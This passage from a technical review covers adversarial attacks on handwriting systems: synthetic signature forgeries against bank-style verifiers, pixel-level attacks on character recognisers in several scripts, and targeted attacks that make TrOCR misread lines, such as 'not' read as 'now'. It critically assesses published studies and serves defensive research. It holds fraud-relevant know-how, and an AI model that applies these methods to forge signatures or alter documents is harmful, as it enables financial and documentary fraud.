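Ngo and colleagues retrained the verifiers three times, once each with noise, GAN images and VAE images added to the examples of forgeries. For the VAE set, they kept only images with an SSIM between 0.04 and 0.08, because the verifiers had accepted dissimilar images most often. They tested the retrained verifiers on synthetic images that were not in the training data. The table gives the range of false acceptance rates, in per cent, across all nine combinations of network and dataset.

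| Images presented | Before | Retrained on noise | Retrained on GAN | Retrained on VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human forgeries | 0–5.68 | 0–4.32 | 0–3.94 | 0–4.09 |
| Random noise | 30.50–61.64 | 0–14.46 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional GAN | 21.05–39.32 | 6.82–19.76 | 0–0.10 | 0.08–0.99 |

Retraining on one generator's images also protected against the other's. Verifiers retrained on GAN images accepted at most 0.18% of the low-SSIM VAE images. Retraining raised average false rejection slightly, from about 2.9% to between 3.1% and 3.3%, as calculated from the published error rates. This partly makes up for the figure missing from Bird's study, although the two studies used different verifiers.

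The retraining seems to have made the verifiers reject images that don't look like signatures, but it did little against good imitations. Average false acceptance of human forgeries fell only from about 2.3% to 2.0%. A generator that wrote convincingly in the target's hand would be a much harder test, and neither Bird nor Ngo and colleagues had such a generator.

### Duplicating a writer's signature

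Giazitzis, Diaz and colleagues (2024) came closer to such a test in *Janus-Faced Handwritten Signature Attack*. They used a duplicator, a program that makes new versions of an existing signature that vary as a person's own signatures do. Researchers had developed such programs mainly to give verifiers more training data. *A Biometric Attack Case based on Signature Synthesis* (Ferrer, Diaz and colleagues, 2018) had already examined an attack on online verification that used synthetic signatures.

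The target was SigmML, a verifier that Giazitzis and Zois (2024) introduced the same year. It uses one model for all writers and represents signatures as symmetric positive definite matrices. A typical example is a covariance matrix, which records how strongly different image features vary together. Such matrices form a curved space, and SigmML learns to measure distances within that space instead of in a straight line.

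Giazitzis and colleagues tested several versions of the attack on signatures in Western, Devanagari and Bengali scripts. The stronger versions added a quality control step that refined the duplicator's output using prior knowledge of how much each writer's signature varies. The attacks degraded SigmML's performance more than twice as much as skilled forgeries did.

The duplicates are the clearest synthetic forgeries among these experiments, because the duplicator models the writer's variation and uses no information from the verifier. They are also hard to defend against by retraining, because a bank that labelled duplicates as forgeries would teach its verifier to reject images very like the customer's own signatures. To tell the two apart, the verifier would have to detect traces that the duplicator leaves, and another program might not leave the same ones.

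The attacker needs to know the writer's habits, so probably needs several genuine signatures. Someone with just one could have a robot copy it exactly, but a bank that compared new cheques with old ones might notice the match. A duplicator avoids exact matches by making each copy slightly different.

### A generator with a verifier inside it

The highest acceptance rates come from a GAN whose discriminator is adapted from a signature verifier. *Block Induced Signature Generative Adversarial Network (BISGAN)* (Amjad, Goeller and colleagues, 2024) builds on CycleGAN, which uses two generators that translate images in opposite directions. One turns forged signatures into genuine-looking ones, and the other does the reverse. A cycle loss penalises the generators if an image changes too much after passing through both, which helps preserve its structure.

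They trained four verifiers on each of three datasets, including CEDAR. One verifier was SigNet-F, the version of SigNet that also learns from skilled forgeries. With the team's preferred training method, the verifiers accepted between 91% and 100% of BISGAN's forgeries. They accepted 35% to 49% of the forgeries made by an ordinary CycleGAN. The journal version, *Block induced signature generative adversarial network (BISGAN)* (2026), reports an overall range of 88% to 100% for BISGAN.

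BISGAN is close to the hard case, but its discriminator was not one of the four verifiers attacked. Success against all four suggests that the forgeries don't depend on the quirks of one model. However, BISGAN and the verifiers were trained on the same datasets. If the generator nearly copied genuine signatures from the training data, the verifiers would be expected to accept many of its forgeries. Comparing each forgery with the most similar training signature would show whether it did.

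The sample size is also unclear. Amjad and colleagues describe ten forgeries per generator, which could give only multiples of 10%, but they report figures such as 96.25% and 98.75%. Most of the percentages would fit 80 images. By their own measure of forgery quality, BISGAN's output is closer to genuine signatures than to forged ones, but they applied the measure to only one randomly chosen image from each generator.

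Marcinowski‐Prażmowski (2025), in *Generative‐adversarial network for falsification of handwritten signatures*, trained a GAN to forge signatures from a limited number of examples. He warns that human examiners, too, may miss such forgeries in digital copies if they use only the usual methods of handwriting examination and don't also look for signs of digital manipulation.

### Forging from a shared model

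Through federated learning, an attacker with no samples of the target's handwriting could obtain a verifier to train against. Federated learning lets several organisations train one model without sharing their data. Each trains the model on its own data and sends the changes to a central server, which combines them and returns the improved model.

In federated learning, a dishonest participant can use the shared model as a discriminator. Suppose several banks train a network to identify which customer a signature belongs to. One bank trains a generator to produce images that the network attributes to another bank's customer. Each round of honest training makes the network better at recognizing that customer's signatures, which gives the generator better guidance. *Mitigating cross-client GANs-based attack in federated learning* (2023) shows that a malicious participant can reconstruct samples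 with the same distribution as other participants' training data.

That work is about multimedia data in general, and signatures could be harder. The attacker has no genuine signature to compare with, so $\lambda$ is 0 in the earlier formula. The generator might therefore find images that the network assigns to the customer but no person would. The attack also needs a shared model that contains information about individual writers. A network that only separates "genuine" from "forged", like Bird's, would give the generator little of this information.

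### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears, are an obvious next tool for forgers. Few published studies test them against signature verifiers. Amjad and colleagues used one as a baseline, and their verifiers accepted 17.5% to 33.75% of its images, a far lower rate than for BISGAN's.

A diffusion model designed for signatures might do much better. *AuthSig* (2025) describes one that works on compressed images to save computation. Standard compression often loses fine details of a signature, so the developers first retrained the compression component on signatures to preserve the strokes. They also give the diffusion model features of the original signature to keep the writer's identity and the structure consistent. *AuthSig* uses the model to protect scanned signatures from unauthorised reuse, but a forger would need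 a model with much the same abilities.

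## Attacks on single characters in different scripts

The only error a character recogniser can make is to output the wrong label. Most experiments on single characters use untargeted attacks, which count any wrong label as a success, although someone altering the amount on a cheque would want a particular digit. By the untargeted measure, undefended recognisers have failed in every script that researchers have attacked, but the results do not reliably show which script is the most vulnerable.

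### Handwritten digits

Much of the early work used MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, considered digits on a scanned cheque. They found that the small changes made in acquiring an image often restored the correct label. Binarization, which turns every pixel black or white, neutralised almost all the attacks. They concluded that adversarial examples for text were "an academic curiosity, not a security threat".

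Binarization works so well against small changes to many pixels because it erases most of them, but it should fail against large changes to a few pixels. Suppose the cut-off is 128 and the attacker can change each pixel by at most 77 grey levels, which is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a common budget for MNIST. A blank pixel can rise from 0 to 77 and a full ink pixel can fall from 255 to 178. Binarization restores both to their original values, so only the grey pixels along the edges of strokes can end up on the wrong side of the cut-off. If the attacker can instead concentrate the change in a few pixels, an $L_2$ budget of 2.0 on the same 0-to-1 scale can turn four blank pixels into solid ink, or push about 15 just past the cut-off.

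Later results fit this. According to *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), the most successful defence of the time did little better than binarization, and attacks that used the $L_2$ norm or changed only a few pixels still broke it. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), a network trained to resist $L_\infty$ attacks was 90.3% accurate when every pixel could change by 0.3, but only 13.6% accurate under an $L_2$ budget of 2.0. A network trained against $L_2$ attacks was 69.2% accurate under the $L_2$ budget and 0.4% accurate under the $L_\infty$ one. The 2016 conclusion therefore holds for faint changes spread over the whole image by an attacker who hasn't planned for binarization, but it is too broad as a claim about text in general.

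The size of the budget matters just as much. In tests from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), the accuracy of an undefended MNIST network fell from 92% when pixels could change by up to 8 grey levels to 75% at 13 levels and 13% at 23. Two weaker attacks left the same network with 33% and 41% at 23 levels, so testing with only those would have made it look about three times as robust as it was.

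### Japanese characters, and a nearly fair comparison

Several datasets copy MNIST's format for other scripts, and researchers still use them to test attacks and defences. For example, *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) includes PGD attacks on KMNIST. That name usually refers to Kuzushiji-MNIST, a dataset introduced in *Deep Learning for Classical Japanese Literature* (2018) that contains ten classes of cursive Japanese characters from old books.

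Alter, Lapid and Sipper (2024), in *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, attacked both MNIST and KMNIST, changing each pixel by at most 32 grey levels. For KMNIST they cite *Kannada-MNIST* (2019), a collection of Kannada digits, but they probably used the Japanese characters of Kuzushiji-MNIST. Their ordinary networks classified 89 to 91% of the unaltered KMNIST images correctly, close to the 91.6% that a simple nearest-neighbour method achieves on Kuzushiji-MNIST.

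The study compared ordinary networks with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs), which learn a small curve for each connection instead of a single weight. The table gives percentages for digits first and KMNIST second. The last column gives the average share of images misread under attacks transferred from the other networks, so lower is better there.

| Fully connected network | No attack | PGD | Square | Misread after transfer |
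|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium | 98.3 / 91.2 | 0.8 / 1.0 | 3.3 / 6.5 | 45.9 / 32.6 |
| Ordinary, large | 97.5 / 89.3 | 4.8 / 0.7 | 2.4 / 3.9 | 49.3 / 35.9 |
| KAN, medium | 97.6 / 87.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 40.9 / 36.4 |
| KAN, large | 94.5 / 78.9 | 1.6 / 0.4 | 24.2 / 14.8 | 31.0 / 29.4 |

This comparison of digits and KMNIST is about the fairest comparison of scripts in the literature, because the image size, number of classes, networks and budget are the same for both. PGD brings every network in the table below 5% accuracy on both scripts, so its results don't show which is harder to attack. A budget of 10 or 15 levels might have been more informative. Under Square, a black-box attack, the ordinary networks did better on KMNIST and the large KAN did better on digits.

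The transfer results are more consistent. All six networks in the study, including two small ones, misclassified fewer attacked images from KMNIST than from MNIST, even though they were less accurate on unaltered KMNIST images. This could mean that the Japanese characters are harder to attack, or that networks trained on them learn less similar features, which would make each network a poorer surrogate for the others.

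Differences between networks can be much larger than these differences between scripts. Alter and colleagues attacked convolutional networks on MNIST with PGD, which reduced the accuracy of a large KAN to 31% and that of an ordinary network of similar size to 0.01%.

### Chinese characters

Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2022) knew of no earlier attack on recognisers for handwritten Chinese when they wrote *Adversarial attack and defence on handwritten Chinese character recognition*. They used PGD to attack a commonly used deep network on images from CASIA-HWDB, a standard collection of offline Chinese handwriting, and the network's accuracy fell severely. Training the network with adversarial examples then raised its accuracy significantly.

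Adversarial training in its usual form looks for network weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even after the worst change within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} J_\theta(X+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

PGD approximates the inner maximum by finding a damaging change for each training image. The outer step then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the changed image correctly. With ten PGD steps per image, every training step needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one, which is a significant amount of extra computation for a script with thousands of classes.

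Alter and colleagues did the same with KMNIST. Adversarial training raised the medium ordinary network's accuracy under PGD from 1% to 66%. Oddly, its accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 91% to 95%, while that of the large network fell from 89% to 74%. These figures are for ten classes, so they are only a rough guide to how well Jiang and colleagues' method can work for Chinese. The MNIST results also suggest that training against PGD with one kind of budget may give little protection against another.

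A given accuracy is further above chance in Chinese than in Arabic because Chinese has many more character classes. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* covers the online counterpart of this collection, which has 3,755 classes. Random guessing among that many would be right 0.03% of the time. A Chinese recogniser with 3.5% accuracy after an attack would therefore do about 130 times better than chance, while an Arabic recogniser with the same accuracy would do about as well as chance.

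### Arabic letters

In *Threats to Arabic Handwriting Recognition* (2026), El Khayati, Semma and colleagues attacked four small networks of the kind that runs on phones, each with between 1.2 and 2.5 million parameters. They used two datasets. AHCD has 16,800 images of the 28 Arabic letters at 32 by 32 pixels, including 3,360 for testing. From IFHCDB, a Farsi dataset with images of 77 by 95 pixels, they kept only the characters that Arabic also uses, so their results don't cover the four letters that Farsi adds.

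Three of the five attacks apply directly to the target. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every pixel, without any search. Square starts by moving every pixel up or down by the full budget, usually in vertical stripes. It then picks a square at random, resets the pixels inside it to their original values plus or minus the budget, and queries the network. If the network's score for the correct label falls relative to the other labels, the attack keeps the change. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

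The third direct attack is Pixle, which Pomponi, Scardapane and Uncini (2022), in *Pixle*, designed for colour photos. It works as follows:

1. Query the network and record its confidence in the correct label.
2. Choose a small patch of neighbouring pixels at random.
3. Copy each pixel in the patch over another pixel elsewhere in the image. In the main tests, the destinations were random.
4. Query the network again and note whether the confidence fell.
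5. After up to 50 such attempts from the same starting image, keep the best one and start the next round from there.

The attack stops as soon as the network gives a wrong label, or after 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, whose photos are 32 by 32 pixels, it fooled two networks every time. It took 80 to 119 queries on average and changed 20 to 27 pixels. The attacker needs the network's confidence scores, which an application that shows only the final letter wouldn't reveal.

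El Khayati and colleagues computed the other two attacks, the fast gradient method and PGD, on a surrogate model, EfficientNet, and then transferred the images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for AHCD and then for IFHCDB.

| Attack | MobileNet | SqueezeNet | ShuffleNet | MnasNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.91 / 98.08 | 95.00 / 95.01 | 95.15 / 97.82 | 86.13 / 91.97 |
| Gaussian noise | 3.54 / 28.17 | 7.65 / 46.27 | 3.57 / 28.99 | 9.05 / 24.70 |
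| Square | 3.54 / 23.85 | 5.69 / 41.81 | 3.54 / 24.88 | 2.80 / 9.60 |
| Pixle | 0.21 / 0.02 | 84.13 / 0.00 | 0.51 / 0.00 | 0.06 / 5.42 |
| Fast gradient, transferred | 50.19 / 85.10 | 65.73 / 58.09 | 17.80 / 10.93 | 19.62 / 3.95 |
| PGD, transferred | 50.01 / 85.21 | 65.73 / 58.83 | 17.80 / 10.92 | 19.83 / 3.98 |

Pixle's attack success rate was 94 to 100%, except against SqueezeNet on AHCD, where it was 11.44%. El Khayati and colleagues conclude that small recognisers are highly vulnerable, and that the attacked letters keep their structure so well that the changes are "almost imperceptible to the human eye". The first conclusion is probably right, but there is very little evidence for the second.

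### What the Arabic results measure

The AHCD test set has 120 images of each of the 28 letters, so a network that labelled every image as the same letter would get 120 of the 3,360 right, or 3.57%. Under Gaussian noise, MobileNet got 119 right and ShuffleNet 120. Under the Square attack, both got 119. Random guessing would also average 120, but would typically be off by about 11. Four results within one image of 120 therefore suggest that both networks were giving the same answer for nearly every image.

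The corresponding success rate looks impressive, since

$$\frac{94.91 - 3.54}{94.91} = 96.3\%,$$

but a recogniser that had simply broken down would produce it too.

The effects of random noise on a score mostly cancel out, so a fall from 95% to chance level means either that the noise was strong or that the network was unusually fragile. Strong noise would be visible as grain across the blank paper. The network could also have been fragile, because networks trained on clean backgrounds may fail on slightly grey ones, as seems to have happened with SigNet features in 2019. Testing at five or six noise levels would separate the two explanations. El Khayati and colleagues do not report the noise level, the budget for the other attacks or the number of pixels that Pixle changed.

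It's also strange that Square did no better than noise against these two networks. Square searches separately for every image, so with enough queries it should push accuracy well below chance, as Pixle did. Perhaps the opening stripes were already strong enough to make almost any image look like the network's default letter. Images of that letter would then still be classified correctly however long the search ran, which would explain the 119.

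A different problem with the transfer attacks is that PGD and the one-step fast gradient method give results within 0.8 percentage points of each other for all four networks on both collections. On signatures, a one-step attack on a hidden network caused far more false rejections than an iterative one. If each PGD step was as large as the whole budget, the two attacks could produce nearly the same image. Another possibility is that most of the errors come from something the two attacks share, such as resizing or rescaling the images for EfficientNet before passing them on. Sending unaltered letters through the same steps would test this. If ShuffleNet still read only about 18% of them correctly, the attack would not be the cause of the errors.

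SqueezeNet's resistance to Pixle on AHCD is probably not real robustness either. El Khayati and colleagues suggest that the network may generalise better on simpler or less noisy data. But its accuracy fell to 7.65% under plain noise on the same letters, and to 0% under Pixle on the other collection. Pixle can only make progress if changing a few pixels slightly changes the network's confidence. If SqueezeNet's confidence was so high that it rounded to exactly 1, most attempts would have shown no change. Repeating the attack with the raw scores $Z$, which don't round this way, would test this guess.

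Pixle clearly does more damage than noise. On AHCD it left MobileNet with 7 correct answers and MnasNet with 2, far below chance. It is still unclear what the altered letters look like. In a photo, a copied pixel often lands among others of a similar colour. In a scanned letter, nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper, so a copy either changes nothing, puts a full-strength speck on the paper, or makes a hole in a stroke. If ink covers 15% of the image, about 72% of random copies put blank paper on blank paper. The copies that fool the network must be among the rest, and those are visible at normal size unless they sit against a stroke.

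### When a small change makes a different character

Specks are a particular problem in Arabic, because several letters differ only in their dots. The same curved stroke is *ba* (ب) with one dot below, *ta* (ت) with two dots above and *tha* (ث) with three. Removing the dot from *kha* (خ) leaves *ha* (ح). Similarly, in Chinese, adding one short stroke to 大 ("big") makes it 太 ("too") or 犬 ("dog"), depending on where the stroke goes. The characters 未 ("not yet") and 末 ("end") differ only in the relative length of their two horizontal strokes.

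If an attack adds a dot to *ba* and the network classifies the image as a different letter, that classification may be correct, in which case the image is not an adversarial example. El Khayati and colleagues count any output other than the original letter as a success, whether or not a person would still read the image as that letter. If readers who hadn't seen the originals read a tenth of the Pixle images as other letters, a success rate of 99.8% would drop to about 90%.

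If a dot covers two by two pixels in an AHCD image, adding it changes 0.4% of the pixels by 255 levels, for an RMSE of 16. Changing every pixel by 16 levels gives the same RMSE but leaves the letter easy to read. An $L_2$ budget therefore doesn't distinguish a dot that creates a new letter from faint grain. An $L_\infty$ budget of 32 levels works better here because it allows only a very pale dot. Limiting the number of changed pixels works worst, because Pixle changes an average of 20 to 27 pixels in photos of the same size, which is enough for five or six dots.

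Close pairs of letters also limit what any defence can achieve. The $L_2$ distance between two images that differ only in that dot is $\sqrt{4 \times 255^2} = 510$. An image with a half-strength dot is 255 away from both, and no recogniser can give it both labels. So no recogniser can be correct for every change of up to 255 around both images, which is an RMSE of only 8. Two MNIST digits usually differ by far more ink than a dot. An Arabic recogniser could therefore have a lower accuracy than an equally good digit recogniser at the same $L_2$ budget, because its letters are closer together.

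Some images are ambiguous even without an attack. In a test set that comes with Kannada-MNIST, volunteers wrote across the borders of the grid, so some images show only part of a digit and could arguably belong to either of two classes. If a model misclassifies such an image, that is weak evidence that an attack worked.

Vulnerability can also vary from letter to letter. Kataoka, Kimura and Uchida (2023), in *Toward Defensive Letter Design*, measured how well individual letter images withstand a repeated version of the fast gradient method, and trained a model to predict this before any attack. They also used a GAN to generate letters that resist attacks better, which is possible because a letter's shape can change as long as it stays readable. A bank could use measurements like these to find the letters or digits that need a second check, though it can't ask its customers to change their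 handwriting.

### Scripts without attack studies

There seem to be no published attacks on recognisers for handwritten Bangla, Devanagari or Korean characters. Bengali and Hindi signatures have been attacked, but signature verifiers judge who wrote something, not which letters it contains. A dataset of Kannada digits exists in MNIST's format, but apparently no attack study has used it, unless Alter and colleagues did. The Arabic results may not extend to Urdu, which has additional letters. For Vietnamese, researchers have attacked the recognition of whole handwritten words rather than single characters.

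Related work on these scripts adds noise to characters for purposes other than attack. *PCGAN-CHAR* (2019) aims to read poor scans, and covers Bangla digits and characters with Gaussian noise, reduced contrast and motion blur that were not chosen to cause errors. Rafiuddin (2025), in *High Cursive Complex Character Recognition using GAN External Classifier*, adds adversarial noise to generated characters to get more training data for cursive writing. This may or may not make the recogniser harder to attack.

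*A review of adversarial examples for optical character recognition* (2024) describes the research on attacks against text recognition as far from sufficient compared with that on images in general. If no attacks on a script have been published, it is therefore more likely that the script hasn't been tested than that it is safe.

### Can scripts be ranked?

A ranking of scripts based on the published figures would mostly reflect how the experiments were set up. The digit and Japanese experiments use ten classes, those on AHCD use 28, and the Chinese ones use thousands. The digit and Japanese results come from white-box attacks with a stated limit on the perturbation, while the Arabic results come from black-box attacks of unknown strength. An IFHCDB image also has about seven times as many pixels as an AHCD image, so the same limit per pixel allows an $L_2$ change 2.7 times as large.

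The results on the two Arabic collections are the best reason not to rank the scripts. El Khayati and colleagues tested the same four architectures on both collections. Gaussian noise left MobileNet with 28% accuracy on the first and 3.5% on the second, and transferred PGD left it with 85% and 50%. Under transfer, ShuffleNet and MnasNet instead did worse on the first collection than on the second. If the choice of collection can change the results this much within one script, a similar difference between Arabic and Chinese would be hard to attribute to the script.

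Scripts may still differ in vulnerability, for example because some have letters that differ only by a dot. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) uses a design that could test this, though it compares MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photos rather than two scripts. It trains the same three architectures on each dataset and tests their robustness at several stages of training. The MNIST networks were more robust in almost every comparison. Because digits and photos differ in both task difficulty and appearance, this design can't separate the effects of the two.

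Handwriting offers a way around that problem, because people who write two scripts could fill in the same form in both, with the same pen, and one scanner could read all the pages. Researchers could then pick the same number of characters from each script, train several copies of one network on each, and compare the smallest change that causes an error instead of accuracy at one fixed perturbation size. Human readers would also have to check whether each altered character is still the same letter. Otherwise, the script with the most dots would look the weakest because its letters are the easiest to turn into one another.

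## Attacks on handwritten words and lines

A recogniser that reads whole lines can skip, invent or repeat words, whereas one that reads single characters can only pick the wrong label. An attacker may also want a line recogniser to output a particular false sentence. The main evidence for handwriting comes from a 2023 test on English lines. An attacker with full access to the model could easily make it output nonsense. Attempts to make it swap one piece of a word for a chosen alternative, while leaving the rest of the line intact, succeeded about a quarter of the time.

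### From one label to a string of text

Many line recognisers divide the image into narrow vertical strips and estimate, for each strip, the probability of every character and of a special "blank" symbol. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) turns the strips into text by merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks. Seven strips that read n, n, blank, o, o, t, t become "not". Because many different sequences of strips give the same text, the training loss adds up their probabilities:

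$$L = -\log \sum_{\pi \to y}\ \prod_{t} p_t(\pi_t).$$

Here $\pi$ is any sequence of symbols that reduces to the correct text $y$, and $p_t$ gives the symbol probabilities for strip $t$. For example, two strips might each have a probability of 0.6 for "a" and 0.4 for blank. The text "a" can come from (a, a), (a, blank) or (blank, a), so its total probability is 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84. An attacker can raise the loss for the correct text to cause errors of any kind, or lower the loss for a text they choose.

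*Adaptive Adversarial Attack on Scene Text Recognition* (2018) tried the second approach on strings of MNIST digits. The model's reading changed only in the strips around the targeted digits. The altered pixels first appeared along the edges of nearby digits, and after a few rounds they resembled the digits the attacker wanted. A person may therefore also have read a different number in some of those images, which is the same problem as an added dot in Arabic.

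Newer recognisers, such as the widely used TrOCR, generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. TrOCR resizes the image to a fixed resolution and cuts it into patches, which an encoder turns into vectors. A decoder, which is a small language model, then picks each token using both the image and the tokens it has already produced. An error early in the line can therefore change later words, even where the attacker has not altered the ink. A plain CTC recogniser does not feed its output back in this way.

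### Counting errors in a line

The character error rate (CER) is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the correct text, divided by the length of the correct text:

$$\text{CER} = \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{deletions} + \text{insertions}}{\text{characters in the correct text}}.$$

If a recogniser reads "A robot may not injure a human being" as "A robot may now injure a human being", it gets one of 36 characters wrong, counting spaces, so its character error rate (CER) is 1/36, or 2.8%. That would count as a good reading, although it reverses the meaning. A recogniser that outputs nothing has a CER of 1, but the CER can exceed 1 because the output can be longer than the correct text. For example, reading "not" as "nothing at all" gives a CER of 11/3, or about 3.7.

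A high CER is therefore a reasonable measure of success when the attacker wants sabotage, but a poor one for fraud, where the attacker wants one wrong word in a line that otherwise looks right.

### Adapting the standard attacks to TrOCR

Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the smallest of three TrOCR versions, which has 62 million parameters. They knew of no earlier work that had attacked such a model through small changes to the image. Their attacks are white-box, which is less restrictive here than against a bank's private verifier, because anyone can download TrOCR's weights. The supplied image-preparation code blocks gradients, so they wrote an equivalent version that does not.

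The fast gradient method is simple to adapt to a line of text. The attack sums the losses for all the tokens and takes one step that raises the total. A targeted attack instead takes a step that lowers the loss for the target text.

The Carlini-Wagner attack needs a new version of its term $f$. Let $Z_{t,k}$ be the raw score of token $k$ at position $t$, $y_t$ the token that TrOCR originally chose there, and $g_t$ the token that the attacker wants. The untargeted and targeted versions are

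$$f_{\text{any}} = \sum_t \max\Big(0,\ Z_{t,y_t}-\max_{k\ne y_t} Z_{t,k}\Big), \qquad f_{\text{chosen}} = \sum_t \max\Big(0,\ \max_{k\ne g_t} Z_{t,k}-Z_{t,g_t}\Big).$$

The first function reaches 0 when none of the original tokens scores highest at its position, and the second when every target token does. Suppose "not" scores 9.0, "now" scores 6.5, and the attacker wants "now" with everything else unchanged. Then $f_{\text{chosen}}$ is 2.5. If a change to the image narrows that gap to 1.0 but also leaves "human" 0.4 below "humane", $f_{\text{chosen}}$ is 1.4, and the attack has to restore "human" as well. An untargeted attack does not have this problem, because every extra error helps it.

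### Causing any error

The test images were 1,861 pieces of English text by 128 writers, from the IAM handwriting database. Beerens and Higham measured the size of each change relative to the image, as $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 / \lVert X\rVert_2$. Since they scale pixels from 0 to 1, a relative size of 0.01 is an RMSE of at most 2.55 grey levels. The table shows one line as the same Carlini-Wagner change gets stronger. The line's correct text includes "The Thetans" and "are presumably here to".

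| Relative size | RMSE, at most | What TrOCR output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26 | Similar-looking words, such as "Rhetau" for "Thetans" and "one" for "are" |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | Words that loosely fit each other but not the image |
| 0.1 | 26 | Part of the alphabet, then "k /" again and again |

Only the largest of these changes is visible. The relative sizes tested went up to just under 0.01, and within that range the mean CER over the whole test set rose above 1. Carlini-Wagner did the most damage at small sizes, and the fast gradient method overtook it only after the CER had passed 1. DeepFool, which estimates where the nearest decision boundary is and steps towards it, was the least effective attack at every size.

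The crossover between the first two is little evidence of which attack is stronger, because Beerens and Higham computed one change per image with each method and then scaled it up or down. Carlini-Wagner looks for a small change, and scaling that up doesn't necessarily give the most damaging large one. They didn't try PGD, the obvious candidate for a fixed budget, which would probably have done more damage than either if run well.

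The mean CER can also exceed 1 when TrOCR still gets several lines half right, because a single output stuck in a loop can have a CER of 3 or 4 and pull up the average. Insertions drive the CER at large sizes, and in the example above the CER fell at the largest size because the looping output was made of short tokens. The share of lines with at least one wrong word would be easier to interpret. Even so, the mean probably couldn't get this high unless the attack had ruined the output for a large part of the test set.

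### Causing a chosen error

For the targeted test, Beerens and Higham picked a random position in each line and tried to replace the token there with the one TrOCR ranked tenth. An attack succeeded only if the output matched the target text exactly.

| Attack | Successful lines (%) |
|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 25.7 |
| Fast gradient | 8.5 |
| Backward error | 8.4 |

The backward error attack approximates the network as linear around the current image, solves for the smallest change that would produce the target, and repeats this five times. Its result differs from the fast gradient method's by only about two lines. Both had an advantage over Carlini-Wagner, because the team tried 130 sizes of each change and counted a success if any of them worked, but tested Carlini-Wagner's changes only at their original size.

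The 25.7% success rate is probably well below what a determined attacker could achieve. The attack used one fixed constant $c$ instead of searching for the best one for each image, and it stopped after at most 50 rounds. An attacker could also choose a better target than a random token ranked tenth. Someone altering a contract may have several harmful edits to choose from and need only one to work. With five independent attempts, each with a 25.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 77% of the time. Attempts on the same line are not independent, so the true figure would be lower.

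However, the successful Carlini-Wagner attacks might not survive saving the altered line as an ordinary image file, which would round away many of the changes and enlarge others. The changes had a relative size of about 0.003, an RMSE of at most 0.77 grey levels. Most of that could be left over from the random noise that the attack starts from, which moves each pixel by about half a grey level. Beerens and Higham don't mention rounding the images before TrOCR read them, but they found that the attacks stopped working when the changes were scaled, which suggests that rounding might break many of them too. Rounding should matter less for the untargeted attacks, since their changes can grow to two or three grey levels without becoming visible.

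### The robot sentence

In the best-known example from this work, Beerens handwrote and scanned the sentence "A robot may not injure a human being", adapted from Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics. TrOCR read it correctly. After a targeted Carlini-Wagner attack, the scan looked the same, but TrOCR output "A robot may now injure a human being".

The example of changing "not" to "now" shows well how a one-letter error can reverse a sentence, and it used new handwriting rather than a line from the dataset. But one sentence with a favourable target is weak evidence of how often the attack works. "Now" looks so much like "not" that TrOCR probably ranked it well above tenth place. The attack also edited the digital scan, so it doesn't show that someone could get the same effect by writing or printing a line on paper.

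*Philosophical Transactions A*, a Royal Society journal, accepted Beerens and Higham's paper in January 2026. In a blog post that July, Higham (2026) showed what appears to be the same example and attributed the error to a state-of-the-art system. "State-of-the-art" describes TrOCR in 2023 better than it describes the small version of TrOCR in 2026.

### Vietnamese tone and vowel marks

Vietnamese would be a useful second case because it uses Latin letters with many small marks. Seven letters carry a mark (ă, â, ê, ô, ơ, ư and đ), and five further marks show tone, which distinguishes *bán* ("sell"), *bàn* ("table") and *bạn* ("friend"). Careless writers already blur some of these marks, for example by making an acute accent look like a grave one.

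*Adversarial Robustness Evaluation of a Vietnamese Handwriting OCR System* (2025) addresses Vietnamese handwriting. The programme of MAPR (2025), a pattern recognition conference in Vietnam, lists the paper in its cybersecurity session but gives only the title. The listing includes no attacks or error rates, so it does not show whether a system under attack misreads the diacritical marks before the letters.

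Tone marks may be easier to attack because they cover few pixels, which leaves less ink to disguise. But a recogniser with a language model can often work out a missing mark from the neighbouring words, whereas an Arabic letter classifier has no neighbouring words from which to work out a missing dot. A test would have to count errors in marks separately, since the character error rate (CER) doesn't distinguish them from other errors. The CER also depends on how the computer stores the text. Reading *bán* as *ban* is one error in three characters if *á* is stored as one character, but one in four if the letter and its accent are stored separately.

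### Why results on printed text don't carry over

Attacks on printed text came first. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) made Tesseract, a popular open-source reader, replace chosen words with their opposites. Noise stands out against the clean background of a printed page, so other researchers disguised the changes, as in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks* (2020). In *Research on Black-box Attack Algorithm by Targeting ID Card Text Recognition*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2024) fooled Baidu's commercial identity card reader in 100% of their attacks, using changes computed on other models.

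These success rates are a poor guide to handwriting. In print, every "not" in a given font and size is nearly the same image, so an attacker can work out one change and reuse it across a document. Handwritten versions of "not" differ in shape and spacing even when one person writes them all, so the attacker may have to work out a new change for each. A watermark, which is normal on a printed contract, would also look odd on a handwritten note, though a patterned background on a cheque or form might hide it. Handwriting may be easier to attack in one respect, because its letters are often ambiguous and the recogniser's top reading may score only slightly higher than the next.

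### Multimodal models that read handwriting

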